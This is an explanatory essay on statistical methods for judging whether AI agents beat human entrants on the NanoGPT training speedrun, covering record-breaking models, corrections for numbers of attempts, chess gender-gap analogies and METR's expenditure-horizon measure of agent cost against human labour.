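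Wergen gives an exact formula for the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail of high scores. Attempt n is a record with probability (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc)), where c is in units of the distribution's scale. As c approaches zero, this becomes 1/n again. With c = 0.05, or about 0.04 standard deviations, the probability levels off at 0.049. A thousand attempts then produce about 52 records, compared with 7.5 when c is zero.

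By this formula, 77 records would take 1,000 attempts if c = 0.077, or 10,000 attempts if c = 0.0072. Both explain the count equally well. A forecaster wants to know whether there were few attempts that improved quickly or many that improved slowly, but can't tell from the number of records alone.

A trend also makes the usual tests less reliable, because records stop being independent. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, found both positive and negative correlations between records. Wergen's review links the sign to the shape of the distribution. A record makes another one on the next attempt more likely when very high scores are fairly common, and less likely when they are very rare. Simulating this null many times is safer than using the simple variance formula.

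The trend model suits athletics, where training and recruitment improve whether or not anybody breaks a record. Some speedrun progress, such as a faster version of PyTorch, also happens regardless of records. But most of it comes from the records themselves, and the trend model doesn't account for that.

### Search that builds on each success

A cumulative search model describes the contest more directly. Each attempt changes the current record's code. With probability p the change works, and the new record time is the old one multiplied by a random factor e^(−G), where G is the log gain. Otherwise the record stands and the next attempt starts from the same code. If K of the first n attempts succeed, then

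ln R_n = ln R_0 − (G_1 + G_2 + ... + G_K),

where R_0 is the starting time and R_n the record after n attempts. If p and the distribution of G stay the same, the expected number of new records is np and the expected total log gain is npμ, where μ is the average gain. The variance of the total is np(σ² + (1 − p)μ²), where σ² is the variance of a single gain. The record time therefore falls exponentially, on average, while the ability of the entrants stays constant.

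*A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records* proposes a closely related model and applies it to the men's 100 metres. The related model has one component for the probability that the record is broken and another for the size of the improvement, and both can change over time.

This model requires a plausible number of attempts. djdumpling (2026) describes dozens of failed experiments in *modded nanoGPT WR* before the 0.6-second improvement from XSA. If one attempt in 50 succeeded throughout the contest, the 76 improvements after the first record would have taken about 3,800 attempts.

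The number of records is a poor measure of success in this model because entrants decide how to package their changes. According to *Who Moved the Frontier?*, 36 of the 92 records combine two or more distinct changes. An entrant who submits three changes together gets one record, but might have gotten three by submitting them separately. The total log gain is the same either way, so it is the better quantity to test.

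The simplest version of the model, in which the average gain stays constant, doesn't fit the whole history. The average log gain was 0.137 over the first 20 improvements, up to January 2025, but 0.013 over the next 56. *Who Moved the Frontier?* lists six improvements larger than 20 percent, and five of them are among the first twelve records.

METR's classification of the records, made with the help of an AI coding tool, suggests a reason. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries multiplied the speed by 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and inventions by only 1.6. METR classes only one of the first 20 records, the Muon optimizer, as an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Early entrants could draw on years of published research that Karpathy's baseline didn't use, and further gains were harder to find once they had used up most of it.

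### Shrinking gains in video-game speedruns

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, modelled shrinking gains with data from video-game speedruns. They took every category with at least 50 records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, which gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records. In their model, the log gain from record t to record t + 1 is

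G_t = A × t^β × (random factor),

where β is negative, so gains shrink as records accumulate. Each category has its own A and β, but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution, so a category with few records can borrow information from the others.

Fitted to the first ten records in each category, the model gave an average β of −1.30. Fitted to the first 50, it gave −0.93. With an exponent of −1, the typical gain after record 40 is half the gain after record 20. (The exponent also determines whether the record times approach a floor above zero, and β = −1 is the dividing line.)

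Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by using the first ten records in each category to forecast the remaining 1,481 improvements. The average error was 0.59 percent, compared with 0.77 percent for a forecast of no improvement. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, the advantage was much smaller, 3.20 percent against 3.33, because every method missed the few very large improvements. When they forecast the record eight weeks ahead, which also required a model of the waiting times, the error on the same measure fell from 3.99 to 3.17 percent.

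They then applied a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks, using 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. Their forecasts of the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks had an average error of 10.6 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for a forecast of no improvement. Gains shrank more slowly than in the games, with an exponent of about −0.6. However, no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and a model with exponentially shrinking gains did almost as well.

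Two of their findings should make forecasters cautious about declaring a break. First, individual gains vary widely around the trend. The top of the 95 percent range for the next improvement is about 55 times the bottom, and about one improvement in 50 should be ten times larger than recent ones. Second, progress in a few of the 25 games switched suddenly from slow to fast. The players were people, so the pace can change suddenly without AI.

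Later studies of the NanoGPT speedrun had other aims. METR studied which kinds of ideas produced the gains. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the contest as a small-scale example of progress in algorithms, but warns that the contest misses effects that depend on scale. The power-law model is still the best starting point for a forecast, because Erdil and Sevilla tested it on records they had not used to fit it.

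### Fitting a model to records alone

All these models describe attempts, but a leaderboard shows only the attempts that set records. In 1988 the statistician R. L. Smith published a method for fitting a model to such data. It divides time into periods, such as years or months, and treats the best result in each period as a trend plus a random error. The likelihood is the product of one factor for each period. If a period has a record, the factor is the probability density of that record. If it has none, its best result is unknown, so the factor is the probability that the result did not beat the standing record. The best-fitting trend is the one that makes the likelihood largest.

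Suppose the record is 100 seconds and a trend implies that this month's best attempt will take 101 seconds on average, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1 second. The probability of no record is then 0.84. If another trend implies an average of 99 seconds, the probability is 0.16. A month without a record therefore favours the slower trend by a factor of about five, even though nobody has published a result. Fitting a line through the records alone discards this information.

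Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record* applies Smith's method to the men's marathon, using the best time of each year from 1988 to 2014. These data include ten world records, while the 1/n rule would predict about four. The model combines a linear trend in speed with Gumbel errors, and it follows the world records more closely than an ordinary straight-line fit. The analysis starts in 1988 because the population of elite runners had changed so much since 1921. Older data would have made the estimates look more precise but biased the forecasts. The NanoGPT series has the same problem, since the large gains of 2024 are little help in predicting what will happen in 2026.

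More realistic models quickly become hard to fit because the likelihood has to average over every unseen result. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* approximates this average by random simulation, so a model can include dependence between attempts and shifts in their average quality.

The cumulative search model is easier. If the number of attempts per month is steady and each has a small chance of success, the number of records per month follows a Poisson distribution, and the best estimate of its rate is the average. From February to October 2025 there were 20 records in nine months, or 2.2 a month. Estimating this rate doesn't require data on failed attempts, but the rate is the product of two unknowns, the number of attempts per month and the chance that each succeeds. A rise to 4.4 records a month could mean twice as many attempts, attempts that are twice as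 likely to succeed, or a smaller increase in both. To account for bursts like the one in September 2025, the model needs a rate that varies from month to month.

### Choosing a null and checking it

Before looking at any AI results, a forecaster can choose a null in five steps:

1. Match the model to the way people work. Independent attempts suit many variants of the same code, a steady trend suits competitors who work separately under improving conditions, and cumulative search suits a contest with shared code.
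2. Convert the records to log gains and remove jumps caused by changes in the timing rules.
3. Fit the model to the earlier part of the period before AI entries and forecast the later part, including the total gain as well as the number of records.
4. If the forecast fails, change the model and test it again on records that played no part in the change.
5. Write down the final model and its margin of error, and only then compare it with the AI period.

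The third step can be done roughly for NanoGPT with only a few published times. The forecasts below use the total log gain from record 1 to record 21 (January 2025) to predict record 41 (late October). Only one of the 20 records in between, number 32, credits an AI system. All the forecasts start from the re-timed version of record 21, at 3.014 minutes.

| Model of the gains | Forecast for record 41 |
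|---|---|
| Constant average log gain | 12 s |
| Power law, exponent −0.93 | 100 s |
| Power law, exponent −1.30 | 139 s |
| Actual record | 141 s |

The constant-gain model fails completely because it assumes the early pace will continue. The exponent of −1.30 is almost exactly right, partly by luck. A forecaster in January 2025 would have had better reason to choose −0.93, which comes from longer series, and would have expected a record 41 seconds faster. If single gains vary as much as they do in the video games, the standard error is more than half of the forecast gain, so the test can't distinguish between the two exponents.

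After January 2025 the gains stopped shrinking. They averaged 0.012 for records 22 to 41 and 0.014 for records 42 to 77. A constant-gain model fitted only to records 22 to 41 forecasts 90 seconds for record 77, and the actual time was 86. Three of the 36 records from 42 to 77 credit an AI system. The constant-gain model is a reasonable null for the rest of 2026, although only one successful forecast supports it.

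The same model predicts about 64 seconds for record 100. According to Brunborg's list, the record had reached 39.9 seconds by then or slightly earlier. The log gain since record 77 was about 0.77, compared with the predicted 0.29. One improvement ten times the usual size would account for less than a quarter of the difference.

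## Correcting for the number of entrants and attempts

A group can take a record simply by making more attempts than everyone else, as the AI system did on the hypothetical leaderboard described earlier. To judge a real AI record, a forecaster needs to know how likely AI entrants would be to hold it if their attempts were no better than anyone else's.

### Share of attempts and chance of leading

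Suppose AI entrants make m attempts and people make n, and all the scores are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. One of the n + m attempts is the best, and each is equally likely to be that one. The AI group leads if the best attempt is one of its m, so the probability is m/(n + m), the group's share of all attempts. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. (The 1/n rule is the special case of one new attempt against all earlier ones.)

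If AI entrants made 9,000 of 10,000 attempts, they would lead 90 percent of the time even with no advantage, so their lead is very weak evidence of one. The probability of a lead can't exceed 1 however large the advantage, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. A forecaster who had put the chance of an advantage at 20 percent would raise it to at most 22 percent. If AI entrants had made only 1,000 of the attempts, the ratio could be as high as 10, and the same forecaster could reach 71 percent.

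When one group makes most of the attempts, its failure to hold the record is stronger evidence than its success would be. Suppose AI entrants made 90 percent of the attempts but a person holds the record. With no AI advantage, a person would hold the record 10 percent of the time. If an advantage raised the AI entrants' chance of holding it to 99 percent, a person would hold it 1 percent of the time, so a person's record lowers the odds of such an advantage tenfold.

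### Growing fields and unequal attempts

The same argument works when the number of entrants changes. In 1975 M. C. K. Yang proposed a model in which a new batch of equally good attempts arrives in each period. The probability of a new record in a given period is the size of its batch divided by the number of attempts so far. If the batches grow by a constant factor a, this probability levels off at (a − 1)/a. If the batches double in size every month, for example, the record would fall in about half of all months, indefinitely, with no gain in ability.

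According to *Records in a changing world*, Yang tried to explain why Olympic records fall so often and estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8 percent between Games. At that rate, an event would see a new record at only 7 percent of Games, far fewer than actually occurred, so growth in participation explained little. A forecaster can run the same check on a speedrun by estimating how fast attempts grew and seeing how many records that growth leaves unexplained.

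The mathematician Valery Nevzorov extended the model to attempts of unequal quality by giving each one a weight, α. An attempt with a weight of 3 is as good as the best of three ordinary attempts. If an ordinary attempt scores below x with probability F(x), the weighted one does so with probability F(x)³. Weights can also be fractions, so the best of ten attempts with a weight of 0.1 is as good as one ordinary attempt. *Limit theorems for record indicators in threshold $F^\alpha$-schemes* (Borovkov and Nevzorov, 2019) gives the probability that an attempt sets a record as its weight divided by the total weight so far. A group's chance of leading is likewise its share of the total weight.

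Weighting the attempts shows that a moderate advantage has little effect on which group leads. Suppose each AI attempt is worth two human ones. If the AI group makes 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts, its chance of leading rises from 10 to 18 percent, so an AI lead has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, far below the limit of 10. If it makes 9,000, its chance rises from 90 to 95 percent and the ratio is 1.05.

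He and Borovkov also prove that the weights only need to describe the best scores, because a late attempt has to beat a record that is already high. This makes the weights suitable for AI agents, which produce many useless variants. An agent whose average attempt is terrible can still have a larger weight than a careful person if it produces excellent attempts more often.

### How much the best score rises

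More attempts also raise the best score. Ma (2020), in *What gender gap in chess?*, gives an example in which everyone in a group of ten and a group of two draws a random number from 1 to 100. The highest number averages 91.4 in the group of ten and 67.2 in the group of two, although the draw involves no skill.

How much a larger group gains depends on how quickly very high scores become rare in the upper tail of the distribution. The table compares the expected best of 1,000 attempts with that of 9,000.

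| Distribution and unit | Best of 1,000 | Best of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations above the average | 3.24 | 3.83 |
| Exponential, in multiples of the average | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Power law with exponent 3, in multiples of the lowest score | 13.5 | 28.2 |

Making nine times as many attempts raises the best score by only 0.6 standard deviations if scores follow a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but roughly doubles it if they follow a heavy-tailed power law where the probability of a score above x is 1/x³. Speedruns may be closer to the power law, since Erdil and Sevilla's video-game data included a few very large improvements.

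A group can also have a higher best score because its scores vary more. Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, approximates the expected best of n normal scores as the average plus σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation. This value grows slowly with n, so a small difference in σ can outweigh a large difference in the number of attempts. If two groups have the same average but standard deviations of 15 and 16, the less varied group needs more than 2,000 attempts to match 1,000 by the other. An AI system that takes more risks could therefore lead with fewer attempts.

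METR found that the gains of the newer models it tested grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending. Random attempts would produce the same pattern if their results had an exponential tail, because each doubling of attempts adds the same amount to the expected best result. The curve alone is therefore not evidence that an agent learns from its experiments.

### The chess dispute

Chess researchers have argued about this correction since the 1990s. Most of the best players are men, but so are most players overall, and researchers disagree about how much of the gap at the top follows simply from there being more male players. They use Elo ratings, which rise when a player beats strong opponents and are much better data than any speedrun offers.

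Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009), in *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, compared the 100 best German men with the 100 best German women. They fitted a normal distribution to the ratings of all German players and used it to calculate the expected rating of the best man, the second-best man and so on, given the number of men. They then did the same for women. The expected gaps between men and women of the same rank were 96 percent of the actual gaps, leaving little for biology or culture to explain.

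*Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess* (Molas, 2023) gives the formula, which for the top player reduces to the average rating plus σ(1.25 + 0.287 ln n). By this approximation, the best player in a group nine times as large should be rated 0.63 standard deviations higher. The exact figure, in the table above, is 0.59.

In 2010, Knapp objected that the method predicted a rating of 3010 for the best German player, when no German was above 2700 (Brancaccio and Gobet, 2023, *Scientific Explanations of the Performance Gender Gap in Chess*). A normal distribution can fit most of the ratings and still be badly wrong at the top. Knapp instead used only the order of the players. If sex made no difference, women would be scattered at random through the combined ranking, so the expected positions of the best woman, the second-best and so on would depend only on the numbers of men and women. Knapp compared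 the ratings at those positions with the women's actual ratings. On the same German data, the difference in the numbers of men and women now explained about two-thirds of the gap.

Later studies didn't settle on one figure either. *A Spatial Analysis of Sex Differences in Chess Expertise Across 24 Countries* (Blanch and Comas, 2023) used Knapp's approach and reported shares from 53 percent in Russia to 88 percent in Slovakia. Ma pooled the ratings of 17,899 Indian men and 1,165 Indian women and repeatedly split the pool at random into groups of those sizes. The best players of the two random groups differed by 153 points on average, with a standard deviation of 93, and the real gap was 167. But even a gap of 300 points would have been within two standard deviations of the average, so the test could have missed a large difference.

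Molas extended this kind of test to other countries and found that the gap was within the range of chance in about 92 percent of them. But in most countries the gap was larger than expected, which is hard to explain by the number of players alone. Hjort puts more weight on variation in ratings, because the standard deviation among players rated above 2100 was 120 points for men and 98 for women.

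Knapp's method carries over best to speedruns because it doesn't require guessing the shape of the tail. Suppose a full log contains 9,000 AI attempts and 1,000 human ones. If the attempts were equally good and independent, the best human attempt would be in tenth place on average, and the probability of no human attempt in the first 49 places would be 0.9^49, or about 0.6 percent. A ranking can therefore give strong evidence of an AI advantage, even when knowing only that an AI holds the record could multiply the odds of one by at most 1.11.

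Ma's advice to compare averages rather than top players doesn't carry over from chess to speedruns, because a chess player's bad games lower their rating, while a speedrun entrant can discard bad attempts. The useful comparison is how often each group's attempts beat a high threshold, such as the standing record.

### Contests in which entrants share code

The share rule assumes independent attempts, but NanoGPT entrants build on the latest record. A version of the rule still holds under the cumulative search model, in which every attempt on the current code has the same small chance of success. If AI entrants make 90 percent of the attempts on that code, mixed evenly with the others, they have a 90 percent chance of setting the next record. Only attempts on the current code count toward the share, so it excludes two years of earlier human work.

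The race restarts after every record, so a forecaster can look at a series of winners. METR counted four AI records on the wall-clock track as of April 2026. One of them, record 32, marks the start of the AI period, so it shouldn't count as evidence about that period. Of the next 45 records, up to number 77, three credit an AI system. If each record were an independent draw, AI entrants' estimated share of the total weight of attempts would be 6.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 18 percent.

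This estimate needs no data on failures, but it doesn't separate the number of attempts from their quality. If AI entrants made half of all attempts in that period, each was worth at most about a fifth of a human attempt, but if they made 1 percent, each was worth more than a human attempt. The credit lines also omit AI help that contributors didn't mention, so AI's true share could be higher.

### Estimating the missing counts

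To separate the number of attempts from their quality, a forecaster needs to estimate how many attempts people and AI systems each made. For people, the best source is METR's interviews with two contributors who together set 25 of the first 82 wall-clock records. Both spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 58, one of them tried about 30 ideas over three days to find one that worked, while record 43 took about two attempts. If these are the highest and lowest counts for any record, the 81 improvements up to April 2026 took between about 160 and 2,400 ideas in total.

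This range leaves out people who tried but never set a record. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that ten of the 38 contributors account for 90 percent of the total speedup, since this makes a large pool of unseen contributors less likely. But all 38 set records, and the concentration suggests only that occasional entrants add little progress. There could still be many of them, and this correction depends on the number of attempts.

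AI systems present the opposite problem, because their logs contain plenty of runs but many are nearly the same. Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs on the optimizer track, including repeats to check a result. They ran one 2,950-step method 31 times, which counts as only one attempt. Codex also stopped some runs before they could produce a result, and both agents spent many runs adjusting the same settings.

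The two agents weren't independent of each other either. They read each other's notes, and by the last session both had built their methods around Contra-Muon, an optimizer that a human entrant had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The company later suggested that its agents may have struggled to come up with ideas because they focused too much on existing submissions.

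Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones. A second robot of the same kind finds mostly bare branches. One agent can therefore be as good as one human, they write, "but two agents are not as good as two humans". Fable's separate runs on the CIFAR-10 speedrun are consistent with this, since most of them arrived at the same low-resolution technique.

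The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that would have the same expected best score as the correlated ones. Hjort gives a formula for normally distributed scores when every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The expected best score is the average plus √(1 − ρ) × σ√(2 ln n), which is what n^(1−ρ) independent attempts would achieve. At a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 attempts are equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones, and at 0.5, to 100. Nobody has measured ρ for speedrun agents, but repeated runs of the same agent would give an estimate, which is the share of the variation in scores that lies between runs rather than within them.

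The formula matches the expected best score but not the chance of leading, because related attempts tend to do well or badly together. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number for 9,000 AI attempts is 95, which would give a 9 percent chance of leading 1,000 independent human attempts, but the actual chance is about 26 percent. The effective number therefore makes an AI lead look more surprising than it is, and is best used as the lower end of a range.

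### Bounds for a real lead

A forecaster can use these estimates to judge the lead that one of Prime Intellect's agents held on the optimizer track in May 2026. The agents made at most 10,000 attempts, which a correlation of 0.5 would reduce to the equivalent of 100 independent attempts. The human count is less certain. The thank-you notes that the two agents wrote for Prime Intellect's report mention nine numbered human submissions. If each submission took two to 30 ideas, as on the wall-clock track, people tried roughly 20 to 270 ideas.

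| Effective AI attempts | Human attempts | AI chance of leading with no advantage | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 99.8% | 1.002 |
| 10,000 | 270 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 20 | 83% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 270 | 27% | 3.7 |

Even the most favourable combination limits the ratio to 3.7, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 20 to 48 percent. If unseen entrants doubled the higher human count, the limit would be 6.4. These figures are rough and assume the whole contest was one race, although the agents built on human records throughout. Still, they show that the lead was weak evidence for the per-attempt claim unless the agents' attempts were very closely related or people made far more attempts than they published.

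A forecaster with access to the logs could narrow the range. Counting each distinct method once, however often the agent ran it, gives an upper limit. Grouping methods that share the same main idea gives a rough lower limit. GPT-5.5's 650 variants in METR's experiment, for example, came down to five main changes. Human attempts need to be counted the same way, because one person may test a single idea at twenty learning rates.

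### Cheap attempts as an ability

One objection is that the correction removes the capability that matters most, which is making thousands of cheap attempts without getting tired. A company that wants a faster training method may not care whether it came from one brilliant idea or 10,000 mediocre ones.

This is a good argument about the per-dollar claim. The gain per dollar is attempts per dollar multiplied by the gain per attempt, so cheaper attempts can make an AI system more productive per dollar than a person even if each attempt achieves less. More attempts can also make the pace claim true, and they help an AI system take the record. But they don't affect the per-attempt claim, which is the one the share rule tests.

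Persistence also varies between AI systems. In Prime Intellect's first session, Claude Code spent about 22 hours idle, waiting for instructions even though it had been told to continue. Codex was almost never idle. METR's software prompted agents to keep going because they often declared themselves finished too early. A system that no longer needs such prompting has improved, but a correction for attempts would hide that improvement, so the number of attempts per dollar is worth tracking alongside their quality.

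The value of cheap attempts depends on whether they keep producing new ideas. One contributor METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If an agent has already tried most of the changes it can think of, halving the price of an attempt mostly lets it repeat them.

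## Comparing AI and human results at equal cost

An attempt by an AI system costs far less than one by a person. GPT-5.5 made its roughly 650 variants on a budget of up to $10,000, or at most about $15 each. The entrant behind record 58 spent about 28 hours on some 30 ideas, or $140 per idea at $150 an hour. For record 43, two attempts took five hours, or $375 each at the same rate. People also reject many ideas just by thinking about them, and nobody counts those as attempts.

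Hours aren't a much better unit, because METR's agents could each use 32 chips for up to five days, while human contributors mostly worked on a single chip. Money is a better unit because it puts wages, model fees and chip time on one scale, and because an AI company has to decide how to divide its spending between researchers and agents.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which human work and an AI agent yield the same improvement. Finding it requires two curves, both measuring improvement over the same starting code. The human curve shows the expected improvement for a given amount spent on people. The agent curve shows the best improvement an agent has found after spending that amount on model fees and experiments.

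In earlier tests, agents gained quickly and then levelled off, while people were slower but kept going. The agent curve therefore starts above the human curve, and the human curve later crosses it. Below the crossing point the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. In a note on metrics published three days later, METR (2026) gives the formal definition:

h = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)},

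where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the improvements that x dollars buy from the agent and from people. The supremum, sup, is the upper limit of the budgets at which the agent does at least as well, so if the curves cross several times, the last crossing counts.

For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR draws the human curve as a straight line that rises 1 percent for every $2,500. An agent that quickly gains 1.2 percent and then gets stuck has a horizon of $3,000, because people would need $3,000 to gain as much. If it then spends $10,000 without improving further, its horizon is still $3,000, although people would have gained 4 percent for that money.

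The curves don't always cross. The horizon is zero for an agent that never improves the code. An agent that beats people at every budget has no finite horizon, so the measure stops working for the agents that matter most. METR's note suggests comparing the costs of reaching the same score instead. If people need $6,000 for an improvement that costs an agent $500, the ratio is 12, and it can keep rising as agents get better. The note also warns that the horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small error in either curve then moves the crossing a long way.

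### What a 1 percent improvement costs people

Nobody recorded how long people worked on the speedrun, so METR had to estimate it. The best data come from interviews with two prolific contributors, who estimated their hours on six records, including time spent on failures. The last column below shows the cost of those hours at $150 per hour.

| Record | Speedup | Hours (range) | Labour cost per 1% |
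|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | $5,350 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | $8,000 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | $600 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | $3,000 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | $1,750 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | $1,350 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 (105–207) | $2,150 |

The cost of a 1 percent gain varied about fourteenfold between records, so the straight line is only an average. $2,500 would pay a real contributor for about 17 hours of work, which would often produce no record.

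To cover the other records, METR had an AI model, Opus 4.6, estimate how long each one had taken. The model used the code changes, the discussion and the timing logs to estimate the hours of research, implementation and experiments separately. METR warned it in the instructions that a short change may follow weeks of failure. It still estimated only about 7 hours for record 46, compared with the contributor's figure of 40. Its average estimates were 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1 percent improvement.

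For the six records in the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the judge's, so METR multiplied all the judge's estimates by 1.58. This raised the estimate for a 1 percent improvement to about 16 hours, or $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The total for May 2024 to April 2026 came to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. The interviews and the judge agree largely because METR scaled the judge's estimates to fit the interviews, although The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* presents them as two methods that both arrived at about 16 hours. With only six records to compare, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1 percent improvement.

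The estimate can reasonably assume a constant cost per 1 percent gain over a short range. The cost was lower before record 19, at about $200, when entrants were mostly importing known techniques, but it then stayed roughly constant while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contributors also said that improvements hadn't become slower to find; their better tools and intuitions made up for having fewer ideas left. METR doubts, though, that the cost would stay constant for much longer.

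### What the agents achieved with $10,000

METR's six agents started from record 78, which had an official time of 85.56 seconds. The $10,000 limit on each run covered both model fees and chip time, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs.

In the re-runs, Opus 4.8's gain was about 1.5 percent (roughly 1.3 seconds) and GPT-5.5's was about 1 percent (roughly 0.9 seconds). Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, and the lowest of the other four was $600. METR equates the best gains with one or two human contributions and concludes that autonomous agents had so far barely affected the speedrun's progress.

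Each model had only one run, so these figures can't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. METR's error bands cover the noise in each solution's score, but not the possibility that a second run of Opus 4.8 would have found different improvements. The gap between $3,300 and $2,300 may therefore be due to chance.

### Which changes the maintainer would merge

The speedrun's maintainer accepted every record in the human curve, so the fairest comparison counts only the agents' changes that the maintainer would accept into the shared code ("mergeable" changes). The table adds up METR's estimates for the individual changes. These estimates come from scores during the runs, so their total is higher than the gains measured in re-runs.

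| Maintainer's verdict | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mergeable, good | 0.6–0.8% | 0.9% |
| Mergeable, but less general | 0.7% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Rejected as brittle | 0.55% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.8's best change gave a larger share of the training steps to the last stage, in which the model reads longer stretches of text. This cut the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390. GPT-5.5's best changes were faster data loading and a running average of the final layer's weights, used when checking the loss. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models than human contributions, which more often change the architecture or the software.

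Subtracting the rejected changes from the re-run totals gives mergeable shares close to METR's estimates of 60 and 50 percent. If only 60 percent of an agent's gains count, the crossing point is the same as if human work cost 60 percent as much, or $1,500 per 1 percent. At that cost, METR's published figures put Opus 4.8's horizon between about $180 and $2,000, assuming the mergeable share was the same throughout the run.

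Ordinary software has a similar gap between passing a test and being useful. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests.

### Easy and hard improvements

If an agent beats people on a budget of $1,000, a company might hope to run it ten times and get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this fails by putting their apple-picking comparison into an equation. The fraction of apples left after spending x_H on people and x_A on agents is

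λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H),

where λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose the agent can reach only the lowest 30 percent of the apples but picks those ten times as fast as people do, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000. After $1,000 the agent has picked 19 percent of all the apples, and people would have picked 9.5 percent. The curves cross at about $3,400, where the agent and people would each have picked 29 percent. By then almost no low apples are left, so the agent's horizon for a second run is zero. Spending another $3,400 on the same agent would yield less than 1 percent of the original apples, while people would pick 29 percent of what remains.

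The company should switch from the agent to people well before the horizon, when another dollar buys as much work from people as from the agent. In this example, that happens after the company has spent $1,350 on the agent. The agent has then picked 22 percent of the apples, which would have cost about $2,500 in human work, so it has saved the company about $1,150. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate.

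In this model, earlier human work doesn't affect the horizon, because people pick low and high apples at the same rate, which leaves the proportions unchanged. Earlier agent work shortens it. The model also implies that each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human rate. Cunningham and Shetty point out that real progress would look smoother, since new AI models arrive often and human discoveries can open up new work for agents. They don't model how scarce computing power limits experiments.

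The agents' results on NanoGPT roughly match the model's prediction of quick early gains and little progress afterwards. Random attempts can produce the same pattern, so the match doesn't confirm that the agents were unable to make some improvements.

### How the verdict depends on the human cost

METR recalculated the horizons for three assumptions about what people spend on a 1 percent improvement.

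| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At a human cost of $1,000 per 1 percent, Opus 4.8 is worth using for only the first $120, the price of 48 minutes of human work. At $10,000, it beats people over the whole budget METR gave it. Raising the human cost tenfold therefore lengthens its horizon by a factor of 120. The order of the models also changes a little, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead in the first row.

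Dividing each horizon by the human cost in its row gives the agent's improvement at that budget. Opus 4.8 had gained 0.12 percent after $120 and 1.32 percent after $3,300, and its gain at the last crossing, $14,400, is 1.44 percent. That crossing is above the $10,000 limit, so METR presumably assumed that the agent would find nothing more. The agent's gain therefore depends much less on the assumed human cost than its horizon does, at least for human costs of $2,500 or more. A forecaster should report both the gain and the horizon, as in "about 1.3 percent, worth $3,300 at a human cost of $2,500 per 1 percent".

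Several omissions suggest that METR's estimate of the human cost is too low. One of the two contributors mentioned spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of 18 records, although METR wrote "several days" in its summary of the interviews. If every record took an extra 28 hours, the cost would roughly double to $4,700 per 1 percent, and Opus 4.8's horizon would be between $6,200 and $6,800. METR also leaves out people who tried but never set a record. It leaves out the contributors' chip time too, but this matters less because each of the two spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records.

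The human cost also excludes the research behind published ideas. Three of the six records in the interviews, numbers 38, 43 and 46, came from outside literature, and the research for those papers may have taken months. Whether to include that time depends on the question. A company choosing between a researcher and an agent can ignore it, because the papers are free to both. Someone estimating what it would take for AI to replace the whole research process has to include it, because producing the papers is part of that process.

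### The harness and the starting point

The software that runs an agent, called a harness, can change the agent curve as much as the model does. METR thinks its harness wasted money by giving the agents constant access to 32 chips. Readers can use the sensitivity table to check how much this mattered. If every experiment and model call had cost a quarter as much, the crossing would have come at a quarter of the horizon in the $10,000 row, which is $3,600 for Opus 4.8 and $2,350 for GPT-5.5. These figures are barely higher than the originals because both agents were finding few further improvements. But if the agents' work had cost two and a half times as much, Opus 4.8's horizon would have fallen to $300.

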